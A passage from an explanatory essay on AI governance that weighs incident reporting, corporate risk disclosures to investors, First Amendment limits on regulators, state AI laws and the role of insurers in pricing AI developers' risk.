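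A reporting duty also works only if companies notice their own failures. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* examined 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database and found that companies' internal monitoring had detected 24 of them (5 percent). Among incidents serious enough for the EU's reporting rule, 83 percent showed no sign of a formal report. The study searched news accounts for keywords, so it would have missed confidential reports. Many of the incidents also happened before the rule existed, and incidents that companies caught and fixed quietly are less likely to be in the database.

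### What companies tell investors

US securities law requires companies to warn investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies had warned about the kinds of AI incident that later happened to them. They sorted the warnings into the same 24 types as the incidents. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident.

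In half of these incidents, the company disclosed the type of risk involved neither before the incident nor in its next filing. The filings covered 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security faults, but only 2 percent of social harms, such as disinformation and damage to news media. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a harm when somebody can make them pay for it. People can sue a company that violates their privacy, but usually nobody can sue when misinformation harms the public in general. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the study measured disclosures and not costs.

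Disclosure has improved a lot for some of the harms that content moderation addresses. Before 2024, companies failed to disclose the relevant risk for 85 percent of incidents in which discrimination or toxic content harmed a group of people. Since then, they have failed to disclose it for only 2 of 62.

The filings are not a good early warning, because a company can cover any future incident by listing every risk it can think of. When the researchers shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents, 54 percent of system failures still matched an earlier warning, compared with 62 percent in the real data. Most of the apparent foresight about system failures therefore comes from how many risks a company lists, rather than from knowing which ones will occur.

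Companies also rarely report incidents themselves, and they revised an existing warning to include details of what happened in only 23 of the 1,901 cases. The study leaves out privately owned developers such as OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, Google's parent.

### When a signal becomes a requirement

A disclosure can lose its predictive value once regulators encourage every company to make it. In October 2011, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published guidance on disclosing cybersecurity risks. *SEC's cybersecurity disclosure guidance and disclosed cybersecurity risk factors* (Li, No and Wang, 2018) compared companies' annual reports with their later security incidents. Before the guidance, companies that mentioned cybersecurity risks were more likely to report an incident later. Afterwards, mentioning the risks had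 no significant relation to later incidents, probably because low-risk companies had started including the warning too.

In the earlier example, if all 100 firms showed the signal, 10 percent of flagged firms would fail, the same rate as for firms in general. AI warnings may be becoming similarly uninformative. Allmendinger and colleagues cite figures showing that 12 percent of S&P 500 companies named AI as a material risk in 2023 and 72 percent did in 2025. Some of that increase must reflect wider use of AI, but a warning that nearly three quarters of these companies give does little to distinguish between them.

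Requiring companies to report actual incidents doesn't guarantee useful information either. The SEC later made companies disclose material cybersecurity breaches, and legal analysts told CFO Dive that many of the first year's filings were vague and confusing. One lawyer called the rule "a failure" as a source of information for investors.

Mine safety is a more encouraging case. The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act required mine owners that file reports with the SEC to include their injuries and safety citations in them. The figures were already on a government website, so the law changed only where investors would see them. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* describes research that compared these mines with others whose owners didn't have to file. The new rule reduced citations by about 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent, while productivity fell by 0.9 percent.

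Investors seem to have caused the improvement. When a company filed a notice that inspectors had found an imminent danger, mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much as when the notice appeared only on the government website. Managers could avoid those sales by making their mines safer. The same pressure would be weaker at an AI developer whose few large shareholders did not intend to sell.

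The mine owners had to publish specific numbers, and government inspectors had issued the citations, so a cautious lawyer couldn't replace the figures with general warnings. But the cybersecurity guidance let companies write their own descriptions. An AI rule modelled on mine safety would require companies to publish figures such as the number of days a finished model spent in testing, or its score on an outside test.

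Companies could still manipulate some of these figures. A company could call more employees safety staff, replace experienced engineers with cheaper contractors, or let a finished model sit idle for a month and count the month as testing. A regulator could make this harder by asking for several related figures and checking a few companies in person. A leader's stance is the easiest signal to fake, since an executive who learns that complaints about censorship attract inspectors can stop complaining.

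### Acting on an executive's opinions

A US regulator that uses leaders' opinions in any way risks violating the First Amendment. The closest court case is *X Corp. v. Bonta*, in which Musk's company challenged a 2022 California law. The law required large social media companies to tell the state's attorney general whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about such content. In September 2024, a federal appeals court held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they forced companies to express views on controversial subjects. California later settled the case and agreed not to enforce those requirements.

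That case was about forcing companies to speak, whereas inspecting a company because its owner criticised moderation raises the problem of retaliation. American officials generally may not act against people for protected speech, and an inspection can be expensive enough to discourage someone from speaking. So a US regulator probably couldn't use a leader's opinions to choose whom to inspect, even though little evidence is needed to justify an inspection.

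There is also a practical objection to inspecting companies because their leaders dislike moderation. A government could use the same power to inspect companies because their leaders support it. This is plausible, since the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into what it called tech censorship in February 2025. Executives on both sides might keep quiet to avoid inspection, and the public would no longer hear their honest views on an important political question.

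Regulators can measure a company's conduct instead of what a leader like Musk thinks about free speech. They can count the engineers who work on safety, time how long the company takes to fix a reported fault, or send the same test prompts to every chatbot. This would probably lose little predictive value, judging by how well Grok's earlier images predicted the later ones. It would also catch companies that neglect safety while their leaders say the right things.

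Measuring conduct can still raise legal problems. A rule that makes a company publish its staffing compels speech, although US courts are usually more tolerant of rules that require companies to disclose plain facts about their business. A headcount is closer to a plain fact than a definition of hate speech is, but a company could argue that choosing which jobs count as safety work is itself political.

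Regulators can also act on some of what leaders say. SB 53 and the RAISE Act prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Virginia's lawsuit against Musk's companies alleges that X misled users about its restrictions on Grok. These rules concern factual claims about a product, so a company doesn't break them by arguing that there is too much content moderation.

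These laws penalize companies for breaches, not for appearing risky, and the maximum fines vary widely. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue a company must have for that part of the law to apply. New York can fine up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU can fine the largest platforms up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover.

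### Insurers

A private insurer has more freedom than a regulator to use these signals because the First Amendment restricts only governments. An insurer can ask a developer about almost anything and set premiums based on the answers. If companies with outspoken owners filed more claims, an insurer could also charge them more without knowing why.

In the earlier example, suppose each failure costs $10 million. Without the signal, an insurer would have to charge every firm $1 million to cover its expected claims. With it, the insurer could charge flagged firms $2.8 million and the others $400,000. The 18 flagged firms that won't fail would pay far too much, but unlike firms fined because of a weak signal, they could get a lower price by offering better evidence, such as a good test result.

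Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers ask about a system's safeguards and the customer's governance practices, and use test scores to help set prices. Insurers usually rely on past claims, but the length of tasks that AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, so insurers may learn little about new models from old claims. Most insurers currently cover AI risks by accident, under cyber and liability policies that don't mention AI. Nearly half of surveyed underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey, only one in five businesses reported mature governance of autonomous agents.

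Signals about the big developers would matter even to an insurer that covers none of them. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so one faulty update could lead to claims from thousands of customers at once. An insurer can't spread that risk by covering more customers if they all use the same model.

A regulator can't avoid the limits on its power by working through insurers. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered a claim that the head of New York's Department of Financial Services had pressed insurers and banks to cut ties with the National Rifle Association because of its gun advocacy. The court ruled unanimously that the claim, if true, described a First Amendment violation. The same department will administer the RAISE Act, and given this ruling, it should not suggest that insurers charge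 higher premiums to developers with outspoken owners.

Insurers could also produce better data for everyone else. Trout and colleagues propose a shared database that combines public incidents with private information from policyholders, and a voluntary, anonymous reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation. Both could record failures that never reach a journalist. The anonymous system could also collect near misses; Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for reporting these in AI. But claims data would mostly cover harm that costs a policyholder money, so a woman whose picture Grok altered would appear in it only if she sued.
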